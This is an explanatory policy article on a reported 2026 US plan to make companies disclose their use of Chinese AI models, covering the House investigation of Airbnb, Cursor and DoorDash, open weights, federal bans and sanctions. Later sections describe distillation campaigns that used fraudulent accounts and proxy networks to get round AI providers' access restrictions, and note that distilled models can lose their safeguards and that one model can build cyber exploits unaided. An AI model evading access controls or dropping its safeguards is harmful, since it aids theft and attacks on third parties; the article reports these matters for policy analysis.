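# The reported US plan to make companies disclose their use of Chinese AI

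## What Reuters reported and what it means

Reuters reported on 18 November 2026, citing three unnamed people, that the Trump administration was considering requiring American companies to state publicly when they use Chinese AI models. American companies have been adopting these models because they cost less than the leading American ones and perform well enough. Some people in Washington fear that the country will come to depend on them. A disclosure rule would let companies keep using the models, but the public would know about it.

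The idea was only under discussion when Reuters reported it. It has not become a rule, and nobody in the administration appears to have publicly confirmed it since.

### The report and its gaps

The fullest version of the Reuters story is AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). According to the three people, the Treasury Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on technology, had discussed the plan. It would apply to companies such as the home-rental platform Airbnb, which uses Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in its automated customer service agent. Airbnb would have to say so on its website. Reuters gave no further details of how the plan would work.

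The plan's purpose is clearer than its design. Officials wanted to discourage reliance on Chinese models without imposing new restrictions that could anger American industry or the Chinese government. Reuters used the phrase "name and shame". So the notice would look like a consumer label but would mainly be aimed at the companies themselves, which might drop a Chinese model rather than disclose using it.

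Nobody in the administration spoke for or against the plan on the record. The White House, the Treasury, Alibaba, the Chinese developer Moonshot, the delivery company DoorDash and SpaceX, which owns the coding tool Cursor, had not responded to requests for comment by the time of publication. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that the few Chinese ones it uses run only through American service providers. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to politicising trade and technology. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the news. Two days later he and a fellow chairman published the committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), which gives the results of a joint investigation of companies that use these models.

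Three sources are decent evidence that the conversations took place, but much weaker evidence that they will lead to anything. Reuters did not say where the three people work or whether they favour the plan, and "discussed" could mean anything from a line in a list of options to a draft order. Reuters also could not tell whether the idea was gaining traction. The other accounts are reprints, so they add no independent evidence. One of them, The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, adds a small error of emphasis. Its subheading names DoorDash alongside Airbnb as a company the plan would cover, but in the story the three people mention only Airbnb. A second Reuters story, of 20 November, which ran as The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, still described the administration as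 "considering" the requirement. No official statement, draft text or decision had surfaced by early December.

Most of the details a company's lawyer would want are missing. "Companies such as Airbnb" could mean large consumer platforms, every listed company, or any business with a website. It is unclear whether foreign companies with American customers would count. Reuters disclosed its own interest in the matter, since its parent, Thomson Reuters, is based in Canada and uses a retrained version of Qwen. It is also unclear which uses would count. A rule about customer service would cover Airbnb, whose agent deals with customers, but might not cover DoorDash, which, according to its co-founder, sends some tasks in an internal system through Moonshot's Kimi model. As Reuters described it, the plan covers only companies, although Reuters had found in September that a US government website was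 using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

A reader would learn very little from one sentence admitting to the use of "AI from China", and a good deal more from a notice that gave the model's name, what it does and where the servers are. Airbnb would presumably much prefer the more detailed notice, since most of its defence rests on where the models run.

Reuters reported no penalty or timetable. It also could not establish what kind of order or regulation would bind companies. Its sources said companies would be "required" to post the notice, but it was not clear that the plan would go through formal rulemaking, in which a federal agency publishes a draft rule, takes comments and then issues a binding version. Without that or some other legal basis, compliance would be voluntary.

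### Why the idea surfaced in November

The story appeared the day before Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that it was their third meeting of the year and that they expected to meet again in Miami in December. The earlier meetings had produced a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of trade and extended a trade truce until 10 January 2027. In Shenzhen the two governments agreed to draw up an action plan for what Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) called "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The mood was friendly, though American limits on the sale of advanced AI chips remained a source of tension.

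The appeal of a mild measure is fairly clear. Sanctions on Alibaba or Moonshot in the week of the summit would have put the truce at risk, while Beijing is unlikely to break off trade talks over a notice on Airbnb's website. This is an inference from the stated aim of not angering Beijing. There is no evidence that anyone timed the plan, or the leak, to the summit.

The second constraint was the administration's own stance on regulation. In Shenzhen Trump spoke against global rules that could hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). At home his administration has adopted some oversight. An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets the government examine powerful new models for security risks for up to 30 days before their launch, but Fortune (2026) described the framework as voluntary. It gives officials no power over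 Chinese developers, who have little reason to volunteer. By its own terms, the order also does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

Officials had been looking for an alternative to a ban since at least July. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), relaying an Axios report, said they were studying regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing, and cybersecurity warnings as ways to discourage companies from using Chinese models. That same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that the government could put pressure on companies that use Chinese AI. "You can't use counterfeit goods," he said, according to OODA Loop's *China's 'AI for All' Offensive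 Defies US Containment Playbook*. Bessent runs one of the two offices that Reuters named in November. A disclosure rule would be one way to apply that pressure, which makes the Reuters report more believable than it would be on the word of three anonymous sources alone.

Calls in Washington for a harder line on China grew in November.

### Weights, open models and copies

A language model is a very large calculation that turns one piece of text into another. Its developer trains it on enormous amounts of text, using a computer to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the output is useful. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the right software and enough computing power can run the model.

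Developers choose whether to publish a model's weights. OpenAI and Anthropic, the leading American developers, keep the weights of their main models private and sell access, so customers send in text and get text back. These are called closed models. Open-weight models have published weights, so users can adjust them to their own needs, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains. The best-known Chinese examples are Qwen, Kimi and the models of another Chinese developer, DeepSeek. American examples include Nvidia's Nemotron. Companies often call such models "open-source", as Airbnb did in its statement, although strictly that term means releasing more than the weights, such as the training code.

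Publishing weights is irreversible. In July 2026, a group of 32 technology companies and industry bodies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, asked American policymakers to support open-weight models. Even they conceded, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), that the original developer cannot control released weights and that modified versions are difficult to trace. Both points matter for a disclosure rule, because Alibaba cannot recall a copy of Qwen from a server in Virginia, and neither Alibaba nor an American regulator can automatically see what that copy is doing.

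Training a model from scratch is very expensive, so many companies take an existing one, the base model, and train it further on their own material. The result, called a derivative model, often has a new name. AsiaOne noted that Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. Thomson Reuters told its own news agency that it had "substantially retrained" Qwen to meet its standards for safety, accuracy and neutrality. The plan's backers would have to decide whether models like these still count as Chinese, and Reuters gave no sign that they had.

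Distillation is another way to pass on a model's abilities, and it is easy to confuse with making a derivative. A developer puts questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a smaller model, the student, to produce similar answers. The student is faster and cheaper to run. A company needs the base model's weights to make a derivative but only the teacher's outputs to distil, so anyone who can send a closed model enough questions can distil it against its owner's wishes.

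That possibility lies behind much of the anger in Washington. In an April 2026 memo reported by AP (2026), Michael Kratsios, who directs OSTP and advises Trump on science and technology, wrote that foreign groups, mainly Chinese ones, were running industrial-scale campaigns to extract the abilities of American models. In July the administration accused Moonshot of having copied Anthropic's Fable model in this way, and Bessent said that sanctions would be an option for such conduct. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios as saying that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, but that covert, large-scale distillation is unacceptable. The heads of both offices in the Reuters report had therefore already publicly accused Chinese developers of theft.

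If the accusation is right, a Chinese developer may have used distillation to train its model on an American model's outputs, and an American company may then have built its own product on the Chinese model's weights.

### Three ways to use a Chinese model

A notice that a company "uses Chinese AI" could describe three arrangements that differ in who can see the customer's data. Suppose a guest at a rented flat writes to the rental company's help chat that the door code does not work. The company's software adds instructions on how to answer, and probably the guest's name, the address of the flat and the dates of the stay. It then has to send the message and the added text, which together make up the request, to wherever the model is running.

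The simplest arrangement is to use the Chinese developer's own API. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. The rental company opens an account with the developer and sends each request to the developer's computers, where the model composes a reply. The guest sees only the reply in the rental company's chat window, but the developer has received the complaint, the name and the address. What the developer may keep and who can demand it depend on its terms of service and the laws that bind it. People tend to imagine this arrangement when they hear that an American company uses a Chinese model. It is also the only option if the developer has not published the model's weights.

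The rental company can instead run an open-weight model in America. The company, or a cloud provider it pays, downloads the weights once and loads them onto its own machines, which process the guest's request and return the reply. If the rental company owns the servers, no outsider receives the message. If it rents them, the cloud provider handles the message, as it would with an American model. The Chinese developer receives no data unless someone has set up the surrounding software to send it.

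After members of Congress began asking about Qwen, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in May that they were "misunderstanding" the technology. He said Airbnb is not a customer of Alibaba and that Chinese companies "don't have access to any data", in interviews reported in Bloomberg's *Airbnb's Chesky Says US is 'Misunderstanding' Use of Chinese AI* (2026). Thomson Reuters says its version of Qwen runs entirely within its own infrastructure. This is a good answer to the narrow question of who receives the data. Moolenaar maintains that risks remain even so, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes them partly to the model itself, because a company that adopts it also takes on the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it.

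Even at Airbnb, a given message may never reach a Chinese model. Chesky had earlier said that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen for its service agent, but that the agent also used OpenAI's newest models and several others, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*. He said faster and cheaper models suited many queries better. The guest with the faulty door code might get an answer from Qwen, and a guest with a complicated refund dispute might get one from OpenAI, but both would see the same notice on the website.

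In the last arrangement, the rental company buys a finished help-chat product that a software vendor has built on Qwen or a derivative of it, so the company never chooses a Chinese model itself. The guest's message goes first to the vendor and then to wherever the vendor runs its model. If that is an American server, the vendor and its host see the message and the Chinese developer does not. If the vendor uses the developer's API, the developer receives the message, and the rental company may never have checked where the vendor sends it. Similarly, when a programmer at an American firm picks Composer 2 in Cursor, the firm has bought an American product whose name doesn't show that it is built on Kimi.

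The House Homeland Security Committee worries most about cases of this kind. It points out that a model can be downloaded once, adapted, renamed and passed into other products without any mention of its origin. It gives everyday examples of people encountering AI without knowing it, such as a pharmacy's text about a prescription or a bank's query about an unusual purchase. The pharmacy could post an accurate notice only if its supplier told it which AI model the product used, and the supplier may have bought that part from someone else.

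## The case for requiring disclosure

Few people have publicly supported a disclosure rule. The best known is John Moolenaar, who told Reuters, in a statement AsiaOne carried, that disclosure is "an important step in managing the potential risks" of Chinese open-weight models. He evidently expects other steps to follow. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, does not appear to have commented on the plan, but he and Moolenaar spent seven months investigating American companies that use Chinese models. Most of the arguments for disclosure come from that investigation.

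### The House investigation

In December 2025, both chairmen joined other Republicans in urging the Department of War to list DeepSeek as a Chinese military company, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). They then opened their investigation on 29 April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, as Jones (2026) first reported in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*.

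Airbnb had attracted attention because Chesky had openly called Qwen "fast and cheap". The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote that using Chinese AI was "not a neutral commercial decision" and asked Airbnb which Chinese models it was using or testing, where each one ran, and whether anyone had checked the weights for hidden faults. They also asked for board papers comparing Chinese models with others, and monthly figures for the customer data that the Chinese models had processed.

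Anysphere had been much less frank. When it launched Composer 2 on 19 March, it said it had further trained a base model but did not name the base. Within hours, an independent developer found an internal label in Cursor's API traffic that pointed to Kimi K2.5. Anysphere then confirmed the link, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base". The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) noted in their letter to the company that Cursor had more than a million daily users and that more than half of the Fortune 500 had adopted it.

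The chairmen added DoorDash on 31 July. Earlier that month its co-founder, Andy Fang, had posted publicly about using Kimi K2.6 for the simpler tasks in its internal code reviews. The letter came nine days after the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model.

The chairmen wrote more carefully in their letter to DoorDash (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026) than they had in April, when they told Airbnb that companies adopting these models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". They now accepted that a company can reduce some risks to its data and some of its dependence on a supplier by running open weights on infrastructure it chooses, and that illicit distillation by a developer would not, on its own, show that its model contained malicious code. Between April and the DoorDash letter, they had held what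 the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) called "productive discussions" with Airbnb and Anysphere.

All three companies provided documents and briefed committee staff, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The chairmen also received classified briefings, consulted leading AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and held closed-door roundtables with federal agencies, industry and academics. They drew on Chinese military procurement records and a joint advisory that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency issued in September.

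The result, the 50-page *Beijing's AI Playbook*, came out on 20 November and describes the three companies as "illustrative, not exhaustive". Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), whose writer read roughly the first 20 pages, found no allegation in them that any of the companies had broken the law. The report also has a classified annex. The contents list does not give its subject, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the chairmen's alarm is based on it.

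Two Republican chairmen produced the report. Only they signed the letters, which they copied to the senior Democrats on their committees, Bennie Thompson and Ro Khanna. Democrats have concerns about Chinese models too. In August, Khanna (2026) complained to the Commerce Department that the government had stopped publishing the results of its model tests, and pointed to worrying results for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

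The House Homeland Security Committee lists five findings:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track.
2. Companies adopt the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance.
3. Much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models, and American firms help to supply the training data.
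4. Beijing deliberately promotes open-weight models to make other countries dependent on them, and the developers have begun to seek payment.
5. The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and ordinary tests may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

The finding that use is hard to track supports disclosure most directly. The lack of an American competitor is mainly a reason to build one, and extraction is mainly a reason to penalise whoever does it. The report recommends action on both. Judging by press accounts, the closest of its 12 recommendations to a disclosure rule is an AI bill of materials, a structured list of the models and other parts inside a product. That would help companies buying AI products, whereas the plan Reuters described would show the public a notice.

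### The argument for a notice

The argument for disclosure starts with how hard it is to track the use of Chinese models. Governments usually track a foreign product through its sales, but a company can download an open-weight model for free. Airbnb and DoorDash both told investigators that they had never paid a Chinese developer, so their spending would reveal little about how much they use the models. Developers also build new models from Chinese ones, which makes their use harder to trace. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, counted more than 100,000 such derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

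Companies' public statements may reveal only a small part of their use of Chinese AI. Fang's post was about one Kimi model in one internal system, but when the committees asked, DoorDash reported that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families. This is probably the investigation's best evidence for a disclosure rule, because DoorDash was one of the more open companies and an outsider would still have badly underestimated its use.

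People cannot weigh a risk they don't know about. A programmer using Cursor may expose source code, login systems and trade secrets to it, so a bank choosing a coding tool has good reason to ask which AI model it uses. Investors also need to know, because if the government imposed the sanctions that Bessent has suggested, a company that depended on a Chinese developer's model might have to replace it quickly. The letter to DoorDash asked about this risk, including any plans to replace Kimi if access became restricted. If the government sanctioned Moonshot now, it would not know which American products were built on Kimi.

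The case is weaker for Airbnb guests who use the help chat. They are unlikely to choose a flat based on which model answers their questions, and they would need to know something about Qwen for the name to be useful. A notice is less useful if, as Khanna complains, the government tests the models but withholds the results.

The next step in the argument concerns dependence on Chinese models. Luong describes a loop in which wide adoption of the models leads to improvements, which attract more users. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argued that the resulting dependence gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". The chairmen go further and argue that the dependence is planned. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", and they say that leading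 developers are running heavy losses with state support. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. On this view, the dependence will be hard to undo by the time Washington has measured it.

The evidence that companies are becoming locked in is mixed. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer changes the terms for later versions, so it depends on the developer mostly for future models. The chairmen say that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. It had not done so by late July, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed it, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

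The chairmen's early figures also came from a weak source. In a letter to Anysphere, they said that Chinese models' share of global AI work had risen from about 1 per cent in late 2024 to about 30 per cent a year later, citing a post on the blogging site Medium. Their reliance on a blog post is consistent with their complaint that nobody is measuring this share properly.

Finally, a notice would burden companies less than a ban. A company with a good reason to use Qwen could post the notice and keep using it, while one that had adopted it casually might reconsider. In their letter to DoorDash, the chairmen acknowledged good reasons such as lower costs, customisation and less reliance on a few American suppliers. But the idea of a notice instead of restrictions comes from the officials in the Reuters story. Moolenaar and Garbarino want restrictions as well as a notice, including a ban on Chinese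 models in federal contract work.

The investigation also suggests a reason to make disclosure compulsory. Airbnb and DoorDash received letters after their executives spoke openly about using Chinese models. Anysphere had kept quiet, and might have escaped notice if a developer had not spotted the label. Other companies could reasonably conclude that saying nothing is safer. If every company had to disclose, those that are open about their use would no longer be at a disadvantage.

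### Moolenaar's answer to Airbnb

Airbnb says in its defence that its Chinese models run only through American providers, but Moolenaar told Reuters that risks remain even on a company's own infrastructure. The April letter to Airbnb listed three kinds of risk: censorship and propaganda in a model's answers, weak safeguards against misuse, and the exposure of data sent through an API. Moolenaar's investigation supports part of Airbnb's defence, since the House report accepts that running a model in America substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. But hosting alone does nothing about censorship or weak safeguards. The letter to DoorDash also asked whether the weights came from a trustworthy source and how a model would behave once it had access to a company's code and tools.

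This disagreement affects how broad a rule should be. If the only concern were data going to China, the rule could require disclosure only from companies that use a Chinese developer's API. That would exclude Airbnb, the plan's one named example. Moolenaar's position implies that the rule should also cover Chinese models hosted in the US, which would include Airbnb.

### Huawei, ZTE and DJI

"The United States has seen this movie before," the chairmen write in their report. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE threatened American telecom networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" the equipment.

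The chairmen cite DJI, a Chinese drone maker, as a similar case. Police departments, farmers, surveyors and power grid operators were all using its cheap drones by December 2025, when the federal government moved to restrict new foreign-made models. The chairmen say that in each case the warning came early but the response came far too late.

The comparison explains buyers' motives well. Each carrier saved money, while the security risk fell on the whole network and taxpayers eventually paid much of the bill. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, expects companies to behave the same way with AI. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), he says they will "ignore security and safety issues" to save money at the start.

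This history is a much weaker argument for a notice. The carriers knew they were buying from Huawei, and the House had published its warning. Police departments knew who made their drones. They all had the information a disclosure rule would provide and bought the equipment anyway. If AI follows the same pattern, companies will post their notices and keep using Qwen until someone offers them a good alternative or bans it. The history supports the chairmen's calls for American models and restrictions better than it supports the Treasury's idea.

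A notice might still be more useful for AI than it would have been for telecom equipment, because AI models are easier to hide. An inspector can find a radio on a tower, but the chairmen write that tracing a model's derivatives is "far harder than locating a piece of equipment".

Many models are also much easier to replace, so the comparison exaggerates the danger. The chairmen warn that replacing a model can take months, and DoorDash estimated up to six months for one that was embedded in a larger system. But the company said it could switch away from most of its other Chinese models almost immediately. Companies that already divide work between several models, as Airbnb and DoorDash do, can presumably redirect a simple task within days. Anysphere would find it harder because it would have to repeat its training on a new base model. Still, no company would have to replace equipment on towers,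 and there is no obvious reason for taxpayers to pay.

### Informing and shaming

A notice meant to inform customers succeeds when they understand what they are using, even if they all stay and the company keeps its Chinese model. If the aim is instead to shame companies, the notice succeeds only when they drop the model or decide against adopting it.

The arguments about hidden use and unseen risk support informing customers, which calls for a detailed notice. Anysphere was asked in the April letter what it was doing to tell customers, in real time, the identity and country of origin of "every model processing their data". Such a notice would be far more useful to a programmer than a line on a website. The government's need to measure dependence may not require public disclosure, since companies could report to an agency in confidence.

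The goal of reducing dependence supports disclosure more as a way to shame companies than as a way to count them, because counting the companies that use Kimi does not make them stop. The comparison with a ban also points towards shaming, since a notice can achieve part of a ban's effect only if it deters companies from using Chinese AI. But the more it deters them, the less free they are to choose, so supporters cannot fully have both the deterrence and the free choice.

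The committees' publications differ on the aim. According to the letter to DoorDash, federal policy should "scrutinize" companies' reliance on Chinese models. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), which purports to quote the same sentence, has "reduce" instead. Scrutinizing that reliance mainly requires information, while reducing it requires companies to change what they do. The Select Committee's headlines lean towards shaming, with one calling DoorDash's use of Chinese AI "A Recipe for Risk" and another, in November, describing American companies as targets for addiction.

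Congress has also considered informing people without singling out companies. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The government would have to explain what is wrong with the Chinese models, which a notice on Airbnb's website would not do.

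Even a neutral notice might come across as an admission of guilt. A State Department spokesperson told CNBC, in remarks that Slashdot quoted, that Chinese models are "designed to advance Beijing's narratives", and customers who had heard this would probably take "we use Qwen" as a warning.

The plan that Reuters described looks better suited to shaming companies than to informing customers. It covers only Chinese models, although a customer worried about privacy might also want to know which American company receives their messages. It would also put the notice on the company's website, where a customer using a help chat could easily miss it, but a journalist or congressional aide would know to look for it.

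## The case for going beyond disclosure

Disclosure would still let each company decide whether to use Chinese AI, and some people expect companies to decide badly. Mark Montgomery predicts that they will ignore security to save money at the start, and he told Smalley that utilities will do the same. He said that Beijing uses state policy and capital to kill off competition in open models, and that it "knows this recipe well". On this view, a company that chooses on price alone makes the choice Beijing wants.

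If Montgomery is right, a notice works only when a company has something to lose from it. Airbnb might lose bookings, or fear that it would. A power company whose customers can't switch supplier would lose very little by disclosing on its website that it uses Kimi, so a notice could be least effective where a faulty model would do the most harm.

"Ignore" is too strong for at least one of the companies that Congress investigated. Airbnb says it runs Chinese models only through American providers, which is an incomplete precaution. Montgomery's reasoning also supports two very different policies, penalties and cheaper American models, because a company that cares only about cost will respond to either. He values the House report mainly for explaining the danger of not competing seriously in low-cost open models.

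### Bans on government use

The government has set its strictest rules for its own computers. In a notice published on 19 October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products, and other companies' products "developed using" DeepSeek, and to remove them from their systems. The order dates from late July, according to Chan (2026), in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*, almost three months before the public saw it. It covers 102 agencies, including the Treasury, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026).

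DHS acted under a 2018 law on government supply chain security (Farrell, 2026, *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies*). The department warned that DeepSeek's technology could "track or digitally fingerprint" users and send sensitive data to China.

Such an order can also bind government contractors and subcontractors, though federal regulations exempt other private companies (eCFR). Contractors bound by an order must keep the products it names out of the federal supply chain, according to the National Law Review. They have had little practice, because the government announced its first order under the current contracting rules in September 2025, naming the software company Acronis AG. Everyone else may still use DeepSeek. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that the order does not cover private computers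 or personal use.

Earlier bans on DeepSeek were narrower than the DHS order, which also covers products that other companies have built with DeepSeek's models, even if DeepSeek receives no data from them. In 2025 the Commerce Department barred DeepSeek from its devices and the Navy told its members not to use it. Texas, New York and Virginia barred it from state government devices early that year, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, cited foreign surveillance and censorship. A Senate bill, described in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, would make federal agencies remove the DeepSeek app and its successors. New York's ban and the Senate bill dealt mainly with DeepSeek's own app and services.

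But the order names only one developer and doesn't mention Alibaba, although Reuters had found a federal website using an Alibaba model only weeks before. The House chairmen would close that gap by barring every Chinese-developed model from federal contract work, though so far this is only a recommendation. Depending on how the ban is worded, a contractor that writes government software with Cursor might have to give up Composer 2, because Anysphere built it on Kimi.

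The main objection to these bans is that they are hard to apply. A news report quoted in Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) points out that the phrase "developed using" could mean a product that sends requests to DeepSeek, or any app whose programmer once asked DeepSeek for help with the code. Agencies might also use DeepSeek by accident through gateways such as OpenRouter, which pass requests to models from many developers.

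An agency cannot remove a model it doesn't know it has, so enforcing a ban would require the kind of supplier records that an AI bill of materials would provide. A ban could replace public notices, but companies would still have to disclose their models to the government.

China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and promised "all necessary measures" against any action that caused substantive harm to China's interests, according to *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026). Trump and Xi still met a month later on friendly terms, which suggests Beijing can tolerate a ban on government use. But DeepSeek probably lost very little business, since ChinaTechNews.com found no public sign that federal agencies had been using its models. Beijing might react differently to a measure that took American business customers away from Alibaba or Moonshot.

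### Limits in critical infrastructure

The chairmen also want to bar Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. Montgomery's remark about utilities supports this measure more than any of the others, because the public bears the risk and often has no other supplier. This measure, too, is only a recommendation, and much would depend on which functions count as sensitive. Using a model to help balance a power grid, for example, is riskier than using one to draft letters about late bills.

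Such a limit would protect a utility from faults in its own software but would do much less to protect it from attackers. The chairmen call South Korea "an early warning" because in late September and early October someone breached several of its largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Since it was the attacker who used DeepSeek, neither a rule against Chinese models in Korean banks nor a notice on the banks' websites would have stopped the attack.

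The same is true of the chairmen's warning about Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.AI. In the foreword to their report, which the House Homeland Security Committee published, they write that an American developer tested Zhipu's newest open-weight model in September. Without human help, the model could build complete cyber exploits, programs that break into a system through a flaw, about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Attackers can download Zhipu's weights whatever American utilities do. The warning is therefore a poor reason to police which model a utility uses, though it is a good reason to strengthen defences, which the chairmen recommend separately.

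### The distillation accusations

The argument for sanctions starts with how Chinese developers made their models. American developers had published figures before Kratsios accused foreign groups of industrial-scale extraction in his April memo.

In February, Anthropic said that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these, which leaves roughly three million for DeepSeek and Moonshot, although those two get far more attention in Washington. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to get around its access restrictions, and Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models.

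The campaigns relied on commercial proxy services, which ran networks of accounts and hid who was asking the questions. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed extraction requests with unrelated ones. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made a broader accusation in a joint advisory against six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, in millions of exchanges since late 2024.

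Federal officials alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. They described distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, and believed Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it.

The evidence that large-scale extraction took place is fairly strong. The American developers have a commercial interest in making the charge, but three of them reported the same pattern and the agencies supported it in detail. The agencies' claim about the "core" of the strategy is harder to establish. Just Security's article argues for sanctions but accepts that outsiders can't easily measure how much an extraction campaign improves a model's abilities.

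Chan reported that Beijing has dismissed the accusations. CyberScoop's article includes no reply from any of the six companies, but it does mention that artists, authors and media organisations are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission. Those lawsuits make it harder for Washington to present the dispute as simple theft, though they don't excuse the use of fraudulent accounts.

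### Why distillation does not prove danger

If every allegation in the advisory is true, Moonshot broke Anthropic's terms and took something valuable. But an American company running Kimi on its own servers would still have to test the model itself to find out whether it writes insecure code or behaves badly when it has access to company files. A model trained on Claude's answers might even pick up some of Claude's good habits, and a developer that had never distilled anything could hide a fault in its weights.

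The agencies' advice fits this reading. They recommended three steps for American AI developers, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*: detect extraction, change how models respond to it, and share intelligence. These steps would not help a company such as DoorDash find out whether its copy of Kimi is safe.

Bessent's comparison with counterfeit goods obscures this difference, because counterfeits can harm the original maker, the buyer or both. A fake handbag cheats the designer but may work perfectly well for its owner, while a fake medicine can poison the patient. Proof that an AI model was distilled from another shows only that someone cheated the original model's developer.

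Distillation has one real link to danger. Research cited in Just Security's article suggests that a distilled model can keep much of its teacher's ability but lose some of the teacher's safeguards, so it might help with a cyberattack that the teacher would have refused to assist. The risk is greater for the victims of such an attack than for a rental company that uses the model to answer questions about door codes. Testing the model would show whether safeguards were missing, and the government could publish the results whether or not it proved how the developer had trained the model.

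### Sanctions on Chinese developers

In July, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, as SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reported. Just Security's article sets out a detailed plan for applying them in stages.

The Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on its Entity List. Suppliers would then need a licence to sell them controlled American technology, such as advanced chips, and the department would normally refuse to grant one. If that failed, the president would issue an emergency order that stopped American cloud companies from renting the three developers computing power to train models. The order would also allow sanctions on the people and proxy services behind the extraction. As a last resort, the government would block the developers themselves, freezing any assets within its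 reach and barring Americans from dealing with them. At each stage, the government would state what a developer had to do to have the restrictions lifted.

These measures would punish the developers for what they allegedly did, but would not necessarily stop Americans from using the models. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. The listing may have slowed Zhipu down, but by the autumn of 2026 the company had released online what the National Institute of Standards and Technology called the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

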